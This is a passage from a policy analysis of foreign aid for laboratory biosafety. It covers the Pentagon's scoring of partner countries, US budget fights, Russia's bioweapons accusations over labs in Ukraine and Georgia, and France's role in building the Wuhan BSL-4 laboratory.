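Donors and hosts agreed most about disease surveillance, which all four programmes supported. But donors usually limited their help to pathogens they considered a priority, while the regulations require countries to detect any serious outbreak. The Pentagon's programme works only on especially dangerous pathogens, which are those on an American list of agents that could threaten public safety, and does not pay for treating patients.

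The overlap on biosafety and biosecurity was partial. The regulations deal mainly with safety in diagnostic laboratories and put little emphasis on pathogen inventories and locks, which matter a great deal to donors. Neither set of goals included anything like joint research. In Russia, joint research had given Americans their best view of the institutes, but a host country could not use it to meet its obligations under the regulations unless a project dealt with surveillance or safety.

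The study also has a result that fits poorly with the shared-harm argument. Donors paid to prevent, detect and report outbreaks, but the American programmes generally had no money for activities that were purely a response to one. The Beijing outbreak of 2004 was ended by the response to it, so a donor who mainly feared imported disease would want to pay for response too.

Standley and colleagues also looked at three projects, one of which was the Iraqi fellowships. In Kenya, the two American programmes paid for a building and a strategic plan for a unit in which the health and livestock ministries jointly monitor diseases that pass from animals to people. In Uganda, the State Department funded a workshop in 2012 to start work on a national biosecurity policy, and officials planned to put a bill before Parliament by the end of 2015. The Ugandan case shows how hard it is to say what a project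 achieved. The donor paid for a draft law, so the project could succeed by producing one, even if no laboratory changed its practice. Safety would improve only if Parliament passed the bill and officials enforced it.

These findings are modest. The comparison covers the programmes' stated aims, and the researchers chose the three projects partly because enough information about them was public. All five researchers also received part of their salaries from projects funded by the American programmes, but they openly acknowledged that they had found little public information on individual projects and even less on results. Some organisations that carry out the work have signed non-disclosure agreements, some fear that publicity could cost them future funding, and some public health groups do not want to advertise that their money comes from a security programme.

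The difference in aims has an advantage, because a government that would refuse a security programme may accept help with animal disease, and both sides can get something they want from the same laboratory. But people may reasonably ask why a foreign defence ministry is paying for a veterinary clinic, and Russia has exploited that question in its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Once the money stops, a host may also have little reason to maintain the parts of a project that mattered only to the donor.

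### How the Pentagon scores its partners

American law requires the Pentagon to measure how well its threat reduction work addresses the spread of weapons, materials and expertise. For years it met this requirement with a scorecard of destroyed missiles, bombers and submarines. The biological entry was the number of facilities the programme had built and equipped. This was a poor measure because a new laboratory, unlike a destroyed missile, is not a result in itself and makes nobody safer if its staff use it badly.

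The National Academy of Sciences advised the Pentagon in 2012 to stop counting buildings and trainees and to measure what countries could do after receiving help that they could not do before. RAND, a research institute, then proposed 73 possible measures. The programme's staff and outside specialists cut these down, tried out the result in two countries and later assessed 21. They introduced the system in 2016 and have reviewed scores every year since 2017. Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework*, explain how it works:

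1. Reviewers assess a country on 170 indicators, such as whether an up-to-date inventory of pathogens exists and whether staff use protective equipment properly.
2. From these they calculate scores from 1 to 5 on 24 measures.
3. They combine the measures into seven lines of work, and these into two overall scores, one for biosafety and biosecurity and one for disease surveillance. They score human and animal health separately.
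4. For each item they record where the country stood before the aid began, where it stands now, the target the programme has set with the money it expects to have, and what the country could achieve in five years if money, law and politics were no obstacle.

The table gives a shortened version of what the scores mean for two of the seven lines of work.

| Score | Safety in laboratories | Pathogen collections |
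|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical gaps in many laboratories; staff mostly unaware of good practice | No thought of merging collections; no credible record of what exists |
| 2 | Some safety measures in some laboratories; staff generally aware of good practice | Collections documented; government willing to merge them but has not begun |
| 3 | Most measures in most laboratories; staff proficient | Accurate inventories; merging under way |
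| 4 | Country maintains measures and training by itself | Collections merged to an acceptable minimum; risks continually monitored |
| 5 | Country trains its neighbours | Country encourages its region to keep fewer high-containment laboratories |

This is a clear improvement on counting buildings. A country cannot score 3 for laboratory safety just by owning equipment, because its staff have to show that they can work safely. Scores can also fall, and Kharaishvili and colleagues report that some have, for political and other reasons outside the programme's control. The column on pathogen collections also partly limits the activity effect, because countries score higher for keeping dangerous organisms in fewer places.

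It also has weaknesses. The programme sets the targets, and the scores come from its own desk reviews or from third-party evaluations in the country. Each score describes a whole country, but one careless laboratory is enough to cause an accident, and a laboratory in a country with a good score could easily make a mistake like the untested inactivation method in Beijing. A rise in the score does not show that American aid caused it, because the host government and other donors are usually working on the same problems.

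Outsiders cannot judge how scores have changed over time, because the programme does not publish them. Kharaishvili and colleagues say only that it "is achieving expected incremental progress" in most partner countries. One author was a division chief in the programme, and two others, including the lead author, worked for private firms. The word "expected" also calls for caution, because the programme bases its targets on its own plans and budget.

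### Whether there were fewer accidents

There seems to be no public count of accidents in the partner laboratories before and after the aid. None of the score descriptions in the Pentagon's system mentions how often workers fall ill or pathogens escape. Almost all the successes that officials and evaluators cite involve detecting outbreaks.

The National Academies give two examples of the programme helping countries respond to outbreaks. In Sierra Leone, it had supported a hospital ward and laboratory for Lassa fever at Kenema, so when Ebola arrived in 2014, the site already had reliable diagnostic machines that mainly needed new reagents. In Uganda, it had equipped two national laboratories and 15 district ones before a 2017 outbreak of Marburg disease, and the Academies credit this with reducing the outbreak's impact. That is plausible, but they do not compare it with what would have happened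 otherwise, and Ebola still killed almost 12,000 people in West Africa. The best-known success, Thailand's early detection of COVID-19, also involved an outbreak that began elsewhere. All three cases may justify the money, but they are not evidence that laboratories became safer.

Accident data is lacking partly because nobody has had to collect it. The law requires reporting on the spread of weapons, to which a laboratory infection is relevant only indirectly, if at all.

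Accident counts would also be hard to interpret. A laboratory that starts to take safety seriously will report incidents it used to ignore, so its count may rise even as it becomes safer. The programme met a similar problem when it considered counting suspected outbreaks of priority diseases and the share that officials investigated. It rejected the proposal because the data would be hard to collect or inaccurate and might penalise countries that had few outbreaks. Accidents are likely to be even harder to count, because often only the people responsible know about them.

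Serious accidents are also rare, so a real improvement is hard to detect even with perfect reporting. Suppose that 300 laboratories receive aid and that each has a one in 500 chance of a serious accident in any year. They would average six accidents in ten years, or three if the aid halved the risk. But even if the aid did nothing, they would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance. An evaluator who counted three accidents therefore could not be confident that the aid had worked, even if it had halved the risk.

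Smaller incidents would be more informative than escapes. Needle injuries, spills and failed filters happen far more often, so a few years of records might be enough to show a change. Regular blood tests can find infections that nobody noticed, as they did in two workers in Beijing. Evaluators could also check whether inactivated samples really are inactive. A donor could use these measures to tell whether daily practice had changed, but not to estimate the probability of a pandemic.

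There are still decent reasons to think the aid lowers the risk of each experiment. Training can correct the kind of poor procedure that led to the SARS accidents, and merging collections leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. The aid's effect on total risk is less clear, because it may also change how much dangerous work a laboratory does, and the Pentagon's measures do not seem to record this.

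The Pentagon's programme received $225 million in 2021. With the invented figures used earlier, a loss of $100 billion and a one in ten chance that an escape reaches the donor, accident prevention alone would repay spending at that rate only if the programme prevented about one serious escape every 44 years. That is a demanding standard, because the historical record contains at most one laboratory accident that caused a worldwide epidemic. But a pandemic like COVID-19 costs far more than $100 billion, which would make the standard much easier to meet. Nobody has the data to decide between these calculations, so defenders of the programme do better to count its other benefits, such as early warning and protection against theft, than to rest the case on accidents.

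### Budgets since 2020

Congress has supported the programme more reliably than presidents have. It provided $203 million in fiscal year 2020. For 2021 the Trump administration asked for only $127 million, because Pentagon leaders preferred to spend the money on hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. The request was part of a wider cut to Cooperative Threat Reduction, the parent programme, which also covers nuclear and chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Budget Would Slash Nunn-Lugar Program* describes the alarm among members of Congress and former officials. Congress instead raised the biological budget to $225 million.

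The Biden administration then proposed $124 million for 2022, a 45 percent cut during the pandemic. *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the Pentagon defended the cut by saying that Congress had added money the year before and that the department had changed its priorities. Roll Call's *Congress rejects Biden’s proposed cut to biosafety program* points out that the first reason was misleading, since Congress had mostly refused the previous cut. Congress refused this one too, with support from both parties, and the spending bill of March 2022 provided $229 million. Supporters cited the pandemic and the Thai laboratory, and evidence about accidents played no visible part in their case.

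The threat in 2025 was more serious. After President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid on 20 January, the Pentagon asked its agencies what would happen if they lost 25, 50 or 75 percent of their staff or closed these programmes altogether. Ling reports that the agencies replied with estimates for cuts of 20, 40 and 60 percent. They said that a 20 percent cut would weaken biosafety work around the world, a 40 percent cut would end disease surveillance, and a 60 percent cut would make laboratory accidents and thefts more likely. This is one of the few times officials directly linked the programme's funding to accidents. But they were defending their own budgets, and they were predicting effects rather than reporting them.

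Congress did not make cuts on that scale. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats puts Cooperative Threat Reduction at $283 million for 2026, $13 million less than in 2025 and the same amount the administration had requested.

Individual projects were less secure. In October 2024 the Pentagon's threat reduction agency began a project with the World Health Organization, with the stated goal that "all countries", in principle including American rivals, could prevent, detect and manage laboratory risks. The project was partly a response to COVID-19, when laboratories ran short of protective equipment and neglected maintenance and risk assessment. It was closer to the shared-harm argument than most of the programme's work. HigherGov's *Global Capacity Building for Biosafety and Biosecurity Management*, an entry in a database of federal awards, shows that the project was due to run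 until September 2028. Its end date is now 3 February 2025, four months after it began and two weeks after the order to review foreign aid. Total funding fell from about $7.9 million to $2.6 million, of which the American government paid $1.75 million and other sources the rest. If those other sources had promised the same amount from the start, the American contribution fell by three quarters, from $7 million.

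The State Department kept its Biosecurity Engagement Program but described it differently. In May 2025, its Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation issued *Countering Biological Weapons Threats*, a call for proposals offering $15 million for about ten projects. The call cites that year's executive order on biological research and gives the programme's purpose as preventing "U.S. adversaries from developing or using biological weapons (BW) against Americans", with protecting American biotechnology as another aim. A biosafety course in a partner country could still qualify for money, so the projects may have changed less than the wording, but an applicant would now have to explain how the course hinders an adversary.

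The Pentagon's language has moved the same way. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for biological defence policy, presented a plan for deterring biological attacks. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, reports that Cooperative Threat Reduction's role in the plan will be to "limit adversary expertise" and protect vulnerable data. In the 1990s the programme also tried to keep expertise from hostile states, but it did so by paying scientists inside a former enemy's institutes. Helping a rival's laboratories would be hard to justify under the present aim, even if an accident there could harm Americans.

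As of May 2026 the parent programme was still running. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) requests $221 million for the fiscal year beginning 1 October 2026, a cut of 22 percent from the year before. In 2021 the biological programme received about five eighths of the total. The same share of the new request would be about $138 million, close to the amounts that Congress rejected as too low in 2021 and 2022.

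## Georgia, Ukraine and the accusation of secret weapons work

The Pentagon also built and repaired laboratories in countries on Russia's borders. Russia had received the same kind of aid for years and knew the programme well. But from 2009 it accused the United States of using such laboratories to develop biological weapons. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it took the accusation to the UN Security Council. In 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence claimed that earlier American officials had hidden the laboratories from the public.

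### The laboratories

The Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia, is named after one of the two senators who started the American threat reduction effort. It is the reference laboratory with a BSL-3 unit that the Pentagon was financing in 2007. Reference laboratories confirm diagnoses for other laboratories and keep strains for comparison. In *Diplomacy disrupted*, Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025) date Russia's campaign against the Center to 2009, soon after Russian troops entered Georgia.

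In Ukraine the aid reached many more places. Under a 2005 agreement with the health ministry, the Pentagon has spent about $200 million on 46 sites. It built two BSL-2 laboratories and improved safety at others. That level of containment would be modest for a weapons programme, although a state willing to break the Biological Weapons Convention might ignore safety levels too. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the American ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in March 2022 that Ukraine "owns and operates" its laboratories. Ukrainian scientists run them, mostly to detect and diagnose disease.

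Ukraine needed help partly because the Soviet Union's breakup had left collections of dangerous pathogens in many of the former republics, often in decaying buildings that had lost their expert staff. Some local governments did not know what the buildings contained. Robert Pope, who directed the Pentagon's threat reduction programme, said in 2022 that the Ukrainians still had "more pathogens in more places than we recommend", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *US official* (2022). His staff were trying to persuade them to record the genetic sequence of each sample and then destroy the live organism. The two sides had nearly agreed to merge the collections when Russia invaded.

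### Russia's evidence

Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes a low-level Russian campaign about Ukraine that lasted a decade and escalated after the invasion of 24 February 2022. China had lent some support three weeks before the invasion, when its president and Russia's jointly expressed concern about American compliance with the Convention at the Winter Olympics in Beijing.

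Russian officials then searched Ukrainian laboratories in the territory their army had occupied. In a paper for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), held that September, Russia claimed to have more than 2,000 pages of documents. It said they confirmed that 46 laboratories had done research on dangerous pathogens under American control, and that Ukraine had stockpiled types and quantities of pathogens that peaceful work could not explain. The table pairs each main item with an ordinary explanation.

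| What Russia pointed to | Russia's reading | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A 2018 assessment of an anti-plague institute in Odesa, which listed 422 storage units of cholera bacteria and 32 of anthrax | Too much for a country without large outbreaks | An old reference collection, of the kind American officials wanted Ukraine to reduce |
| Surveys of infections in migratory birds and bats | Research on animals as a means of delivering weapons | Wild animals carry diseases across borders, so health officials monitor them |
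| The 2005 agreement, under which Ukraine sends copies of strains to the United States | Grounds for suspecting military work | The copies help American scientists recognise the strain in a later outbreak or attack |
| An alleged order by the health ministry, before the invasion, to destroy samples | Destruction of evidence | WHO reportedly urged Ukraine to destroy samples in case the fighting released them |
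| An American patent from 2015 | A device for delivering biological weapons | A patent does not show that anyone built the device or took it to Ukraine |

Both sides accept that the Pentagon paid, that Ukrainian institutes held dangerous strains, and that scientists tested wild birds. Russia had to show that the purpose was hostile, and its documents are weak evidence of that. Two years later, the Russian Defence Ministry (2024) was still presenting slides of projects that included a survey of African swine fever in wild animals and tests for glanders, a disease of horses. These are normal subjects for veterinary services in a farming country.

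The Odesa collection most needs an answer, because even the Americans thought Ukraine kept too many pathogens. But an institute that studies cholera and anthrax needs strains for diagnosis and comparison even when there is no outbreak. The Pentagon also pressed Ukraine to destroy live samples, which it would have had no reason to do if it had wanted a stockpile.

American and Ukrainian officials denied the allegations from the start. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2022 that her agencies did not assess Ukraine to be pursuing biological or nuclear weapons. The State Department assessed that Russia itself had an offensive biological weapons programme. Both statements came from the United States, which was a party to the dispute. The UN's disarmament office, a more neutral source, repeatedly told the Security Council that it was not aware of any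 biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia replied that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. This was a fair point about the limits of the office's knowledge, but it was not evidence for the accusation.

Norway's examination was more informative because its officials had gone through the papers. They concluded that the complaint consisted mostly of Russia's assertions and interpretations and did not give sufficient reason for an investigation.

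The academic specialists Houser, Koblentz and Lentzos also called the allegations unfounded in a 2023 article for the journal *Health Security* on how Ukraine manages biological risks. They warned that even false charges can badly damage disarmament. According to the Pandora Report, the article also documents that Ukraine complies with the Convention and takes laboratory safety and security seriously. Koblentz directs the university programme that publishes the newsletter, so the two sources are not independent.

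### The complaint under the Convention

Article V of the Convention allows a member to call the others together to discuss a suspected breach. Russia invoked it on 29 June 2022. Members had used it only once before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects over the island. Delegates from 89 member states met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September 2022, in eight closed sessions (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*).

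The United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations. Russia then said it had still not received satisfactory explanations. American diplomats later complained that Russia had circulated a draft of the meeting's conclusions before hearing either country speak.

No other state formally accused the two countries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* (2022) counts eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its allegations. Sundelson and colleagues put the number that rejected them at 42. By these counts, more than 30 of the members present took neither side. The final report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting says only that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

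The meeting was unlikely to end any other way, because it decided by consensus and both the accuser and the accused had to agree to any finding. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a post on a legal blog, calls this a fundamental flaw. It suggests deciding by a large qualified majority instead, but concedes that such a vote would express the members' collective judgement and would not establish the facts.

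Russia next turned to Article VI, which lets a member complain to the Security Council and which nobody had used before. On 24 October it submitted 309 pages, much of which it had already shown to the Council or the Geneva meeting. It also proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, to report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which was not on the Council.

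The Council voted on the proposal on 2 November. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without the three votes against it.

The ten abstaining states had different reasons, which the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises. Ireland and Albania said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. Mexico thought it unrealistic to set up a commission and receive its report within 28 days. The United Arab Emirates did not want to set a precedent before members had agreed how such an investigation should work. Ghana thought an investigation required a compelling initial case.

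China argued that Russia's questions deserved answers, but it never endorsed the accusation. It may also have liked the proposed commission because, as a permanent member of the Council, it would have had a seat on any similar body in future, including one that investigated China.

Russia continued its campaign at the Convention's review conference, which is held every five years and opened later that month. Sundelson and colleagues timed the recordings and found that delegates spent just over three hours on the allegations and related matters, about 5.5 percent of the recorded time. The dispute still led the conference to drop the whole section of its final document that normally reviews how the treaty is working, because Russia insisted on recording its concerns as unresolved and the United States and Ukraine refused.

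The dispute also blocked a small measure to improve laboratory safety. France, Senegal and Togo had proposed a website where countries could share good practice in biosafety and biosecurity. Russia objected that biosafety was not a core part of the Convention and that the conference should first resolve the alleged violations. Since every decision required consensus, the proposal went into an annex and had no effect.

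The United States later told the Convention's working group that it considered the consultation "completed and closed", according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Russia disagreed, and in December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was still claiming that documents indicated the development of weapons components near Russia's borders.

### Why inspection could not settle the dispute

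The Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add verification, but the United States blocked it in 2001. Russia has cited this decision ever since as a sign that the United States has something to hide. The United States has since said it is interested in new talks. India and Brazil, which did not back Russia's complaint, both called for binding verification during the Security Council debate.

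The Security Council could not simply have sent its own team either. Article VI has no rules on who should investigate, what they may examine or how long they should take. The team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter any Ukrainian territory, including the parts that Russia held. Russian officials had already removed documents from some laboratories, so inspectors who found something incriminating there would have had to ask whether it had been in the building before the Russians arrived.

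Even a properly run inspection would have struggled to settle whether the laboratories were doing secret weapons work. Inspectors can count vials, compare them with an inventory and look for equipment that doesn't suit a laboratory's stated work. They might also find traces left by growing an organism in large fermenters or drying it into powder. But they cannot tell from a frozen strain of anthrax whether its owner wants to diagnose the disease or spread it, and they cannot rule out secret work at a site they have not visited. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* argues for better technical methods, which would help more with finding traces than with settling a dispute about intentions.

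Openness had already failed to convince Russia in Georgia. In 2018, experts and diplomats from 17 countries visited the Lugar Center and rejected the claims about it. Russia's delegation told the 2022 review conference that Western countries programme such visits in advance. This objection has some merit, since a host chooses the date and can prepare the rooms. But it applies to every voluntary visit, so no such visit could have satisfied Russia.

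The United States and Ukraine also made a good deal of information public. The US embassy in Kyiv described the programme on its website, and officials discussed it in budget requests and congressional hearings. In March 2022 the United States issued a video about it, and before the Geneva meeting it published a paper for the other members. The sessions were closed, but the members released documents and statements afterwards, which Think Global Health calls a "historic effort at transparency".

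Some of this openness gave Russia more material for its accusations. Its papers for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting quote the 2005 agreement's provisions on storing pathogens and sending copies to the United States as grounds for suspicion, even though both governments that signed the agreement were willing to defend it in public.

Russia also proposed that states fill in a form about their biological activities abroad. The form might have been useful in other circumstances, and it would have covered much of what the United States had already disclosed. But other governments feared that accepting it would make the allegations look legitimate, and that rejecting it might anger Russia and lead it to withhold agreement on other matters.

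### The American intelligence release of June 2026

The next serious challenge came from Washington in May 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, began a review of American-funded laboratories abroad. bne IntelliNews' *Gabbard’s overseas biolab probe revives debate over US-funded research in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 120 laboratories, over 40 of them in Ukraine, and that many had links to the Pentagon's threat reduction programme.

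On 12 June her office, known as ODNI, released what it called new evidence. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) claims that officials had "knowingly withheld" this evidence about laboratories in more than 30 countries and had accused people who mentioned the laboratories of being foreign agents. It also says that many of the laboratories have worked with hazardous pathogens, and that some of this work was dangerous gain-of-function research with little oversight. Gabbard linked the release to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to end federal funding for such research abroad.

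According to the Pandora Report, the documents consisted of four slides: a draft memo with unresolved, blacked-out comments in its margins, a map that the newsletter considers grossly inaccurate, and two pages of charts based on American budget data and a company's work. None came from a finished intelligence assessment. The Express Tribune's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard claims US ran 120 biolabs across 30 countries* (2026) reports that the material identified only four laboratories, all in Ukraine.

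Laura Loomer, an activist who supports Trump, pointed out that the last two slides had appeared in a Russian briefing. The figures on them originally came from American sources, so this does not make them false, but it is hard to see how ODNI could present them as newly discovered intelligence. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger", and the Ukrainian foreign and health ministries issued denials. Russian state media publicised the release enthusiastically.

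The claim that the United States hid the programme does not fit the record. The United States had told other members of the Convention in 2022 that it supported 46 sites in Ukraine, and Roll Call had reported that year that the programme helped some 30 countries. The annual budget requests were public. Some of the laboratories in Ukraine date from Trump's first term, according to the Pandora Report.

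Gabbard had a better case on the details, because little about individual projects was public, as Standley and colleagues had found. Critics also complain that the money passes through several agencies, contractors and sub-grantees, so even members of Congress can struggle to learn which experiments it pays for. A complete list of laboratories, with their funders and the general nature of their work, would have met this complaint. ODNI did not publish one or say which laboratories had carried out gain-of-function research.

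The Biden administration's first replies to Russia had also been confusing. In March 2022 Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told Congress that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that Washington feared Russian forces might seize them. At about the same time, the administration denied that the United States owned or operated biological laboratories in Ukraine. Both statements were accurate, because the laboratories belonged to Ukraine. But anyone who heard only the denial could easily have thought the United States had nothing to do with the laboratories, and felt deceived on learning that it had paid for many of them.

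ODNI's concern about laboratories in a war zone was reasonable. It cited an earlier intelligence warning that an American-funded laboratory in Ukraine probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack, seizure or damage. Shelling can cut the power to a freezer or breach a wall, and soldiers who occupy a laboratory may not know what it contains. But this danger was also public knowledge. The UN's disarmament chief had raised it in the Security Council in March 2022, and Pope said publicly at the time that his programme had lost contact with biosafety staff at the Ukrainian laboratories. The war would have endangered the old collections even if the Pentagon had never paid for better locks, and merging the collections earlier would have left fewer places to protect.

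Gabbard ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information on the laboratories, and her office said, without giving details, that this had already revealed clinical trials that raised ethical, financial and security concerns. She has since left office, and it is unclear whether the review led to any closures or a fuller account of what the laboratories do.

### Why useful aid looks suspicious

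Several features that made the aid effective also made it easy to attack. No civilian agency had taken on the task at this scale, while the Pentagon had the budget, the engineers and a mandate from Congress to deal with the remains of the Soviet weapons programme. But its role meant that the American military was paying for work on dangerous pathogens in countries on Russia's border. Officials in Moscow could therefore point to a real military connection and claim that its purpose was sinister.

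The pathogens caused a similar problem. The programme sought out the most dangerous collections because theft or an accident there could do the most harm, so its staff worked with the organisms that a weapons programme would want. Merging collections also puts more material in one building, where it looks more like a stockpile. Russia even used good record-keeping against the programme, presenting the totals in the 2018 Odesa assessment as evidence of stockpiling.

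Geography added to the suspicion. The Soviet collections that needed attention were in former Soviet republics, several of which border Russia. A survey of diseases in migratory birds there produces data relevant to Russian territory, and Russia complained about this. A neighbour that trusted the programme might have asked for the results instead.

Secrecy had some justification, since a public list of where each pathogen is stored would help terrorists. A host government may also prefer not to publicise its ties with the Pentagon. But because few people had heard of the programme before 2022, many learned of it from Russia's accusations, and American officials had to explain it during a war.

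Russia may not have believed its own accusation. It had taken part in the same programme, kept resubmitting material that had failed to persuade others, and used the accusation to help justify its invasion of Ukraine. Greater openness would probably not have changed Russia's position, but it might have made more difference to the governments that took neither side in Geneva, or to Americans who first heard of the laboratories from someone claiming to expose them.

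A donor could reduce the suspicion by paying through a health agency, publishing a plain description of every project and inviting critics to join visits. But a health agency may have less money and less interest in guarding old weapons strains, published descriptions give an accuser more material to quote, and a hostile visitor may learn where security is weak. How donors handle this matters to some developing countries because they rely on the Convention's promise of peaceful cooperation under Article X. During the Security Council's discussions, several of them worried that accusations like Russia's could discredit ordinary laboratory aid.

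## France and the construction of the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory

Most of the American aid went to existing laboratories, but in Wuhan France helped China create a new one. It belongs to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and was the first BSL-4 laboratory on the Chinese mainland. Le Monde's *Dans la jungle des labos de Wuhan* (2020) describes it as a square grey blockhouse in a suburb about 30 kilometres from the city. French officials disagreed for years about whether to supply it. By the time it began work in 2018, France had almost no say in what happened inside.

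### A request after SARS

The Academy approved a BSL-4 laboratory in 2003, around the time of the SARS epidemic. Chen Zhu, the Academy's vice-president, and Yuan Zhiming of the Wuhan institute went to France to persuade experts to take on the job, according to ThePrint's *Hundreds of viruses, decade to build*, which summarises a Washington Post article. Yuan later became the laboratory's director, and a French biosecurity expert called it the "project of Yuan's life".

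France was a natural choice because Lyon already had a BSL-4 laboratory, run by Inserm, the national medical research institute. The laboratory's director, Hervé Raoul, told Inserm's magazine Science&Santé (2017) that Chen and Yuan wanted French technical expertise. China chose Wuhan as the site. Raoul thought this was partly because the Wuhan institute did good work and partly because such laboratories are hard to place in the largest cities. Shanghai had had to give up even a BSL-3 project.

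Yuan wanted the laboratory partly for research on Ebola. In China Daily's *Top-level lab gears up to study Ebola virus*, he explains that his colleagues had worked on Ebola tests and treatments for eight years using only individual genes or proteins, because without a BSL-4 laboratory they could not experiment with live virus or test it on animals. He was also concerned because about a million Chinese people worked in Africa. "Viruses don't know borders," he says in Scientific American's *China to Permit Lab Poised to Study World's Most Dangerous Pathogens*, a February 2017 news report. Raoul mentioned Nipah, a bat virus that had already caused outbreaks in Malaysia, Bangladesh and India and might well be present in China.

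So China wanted the building in order to start experiments that it had been unable to do, not to make existing work safer. A BSL-4 laboratory is the safest place for such experiments, but enabling them (the activity effect) was the whole purpose of the project. The partial exception is work that could have been done at BSL-3, such as the laboratory's first planned project, on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and a later one on SARS.

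### Why France agreed

French prime minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin went to Beijing in April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, and began talks on fighting such diseases together. Presidents Jacques Chirac and Hu Jintao concluded a first agreement in January 2004 and a second, which covered the laboratory, on 9 October that year. The SARS infections at the Beijing institute occurred between the two agreements.

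*The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, an investigation by Laske and Massey for the French news site Mediapart, gives the fullest history of what followed. Many of its sources were officials who spoke anonymously in 2020, when they could easily claim to have foreseen trouble, but it also quotes the agreement and a 2010 foreign ministry note.

France officially justified the laboratory as a means of disease control. In his speech at its opening, *Discours de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, Premier ministre à la cérémonie d'accréditation* (2017), Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve said that France saw a need for more research close to where epidemics begin, and mentioned SARS, chikungunya, Zika and Ebola. Laurent Bili, the French ambassador to China, made the same case under oath three years later, telling the Assemblée nationale that the real challenge for emerging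 diseases was in China (*Audition de M. Laurent Bili, ambassadeur de France en Chine*, 2020). This resembles the shared-harm argument, except that the harm comes from nature. Neither man presented the laboratory as a way to prevent accidents in Chinese laboratories, although the Beijing infections would have been an obvious example.

France also had diplomatic reasons. It had opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, feared isolation and wanted closer ties with Moscow and Beijing, according to Le Monde (2020). The disease agreement was one of 20 that France and China signed during Chirac's five-day visit in October 2004. Xinhua's *China, France sign 20 agreements* (2004) lists others on railways, aviation, telecommunications and finance. Signing them together doesn't prove that France exchanged the laboratory for contracts, but a civil servant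 who worked on the project told Laske and Massey that he never understood why his superiors were so insistent, and wondered what France was getting in return.

Raffarin recalls that Inserm, the Institut Pasteur, the Lyon laboratory and the businessman Alain Mérieux overcame the initial doubts and convinced Chirac and six ministers. Mérieux, whose family companies make medical tests and vaccines, had supported the idea of a Chinese BSL-4 laboratory since the mid-1990s, well before SARS. He knew Chinese officials through a regional partnership with Shanghai. From 2008 to January 2015, he was the French co-president of the committee that oversaw the agreement.

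The extent of his companies' involvement is disputed. Mérieux says he served in a personal capacity and that neither his companies nor his family's foundation helped create the laboratory. But Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported before the opening that the foundation had supervised the technology transfer, and AFP's *China to open first high security bio laboratory* (2014) says the laboratory was built in cooperation with Institut Mérieux, the parent company.

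### The fear of a military copy

Defence and intelligence officials worried most that China would copy the laboratory and put the copy under army control. Gérard Araud, who was in charge of strategic affairs at the foreign ministry until 2003, told Le Monde that his colleagues were convinced China wanted a biological weapons research programme. He said it was very difficult to ensure that a BSL-4 laboratory would not contribute to such a programme in some way. The objection came up again under Nicolas Sarkozy, who became president in 2007. His foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, remembers the foreign intelligence service warning him that "a lot of virus is going to come our way".

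Supporters answered that partnership was itself a safeguard. Raoul argued that scientific collaboration is a good way to keep a laboratory from being used for other ends. Bili told the parliamentary inquiry that if China were doing weapons work, it would not choose the one laboratory that had a foreign partner. This is plausible for the Wuhan building itself, but it does not answer the worry about copying. A government could keep its weapons work away from foreigners and still use what it had learned from them somewhere else, as American auditors had warned in Russia's case.

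China planned more BSL-4 laboratories. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported a science ministry plan for five to seven by 2025. In early 2017 one in Harbin was awaiting accreditation, and the next two were expected in Beijing and Kunming. U.S. Right to Know, an American campaign group that obtained official documents, found that the Kunming laboratory had been accredited with little publicity. The 2004 agreement covered the parts and know-how for a high-security "facility or facilities", so it did not limit the transfer to one building. However, the existence of these other laboratories does not show that China reused French drawings or that the army runs them.

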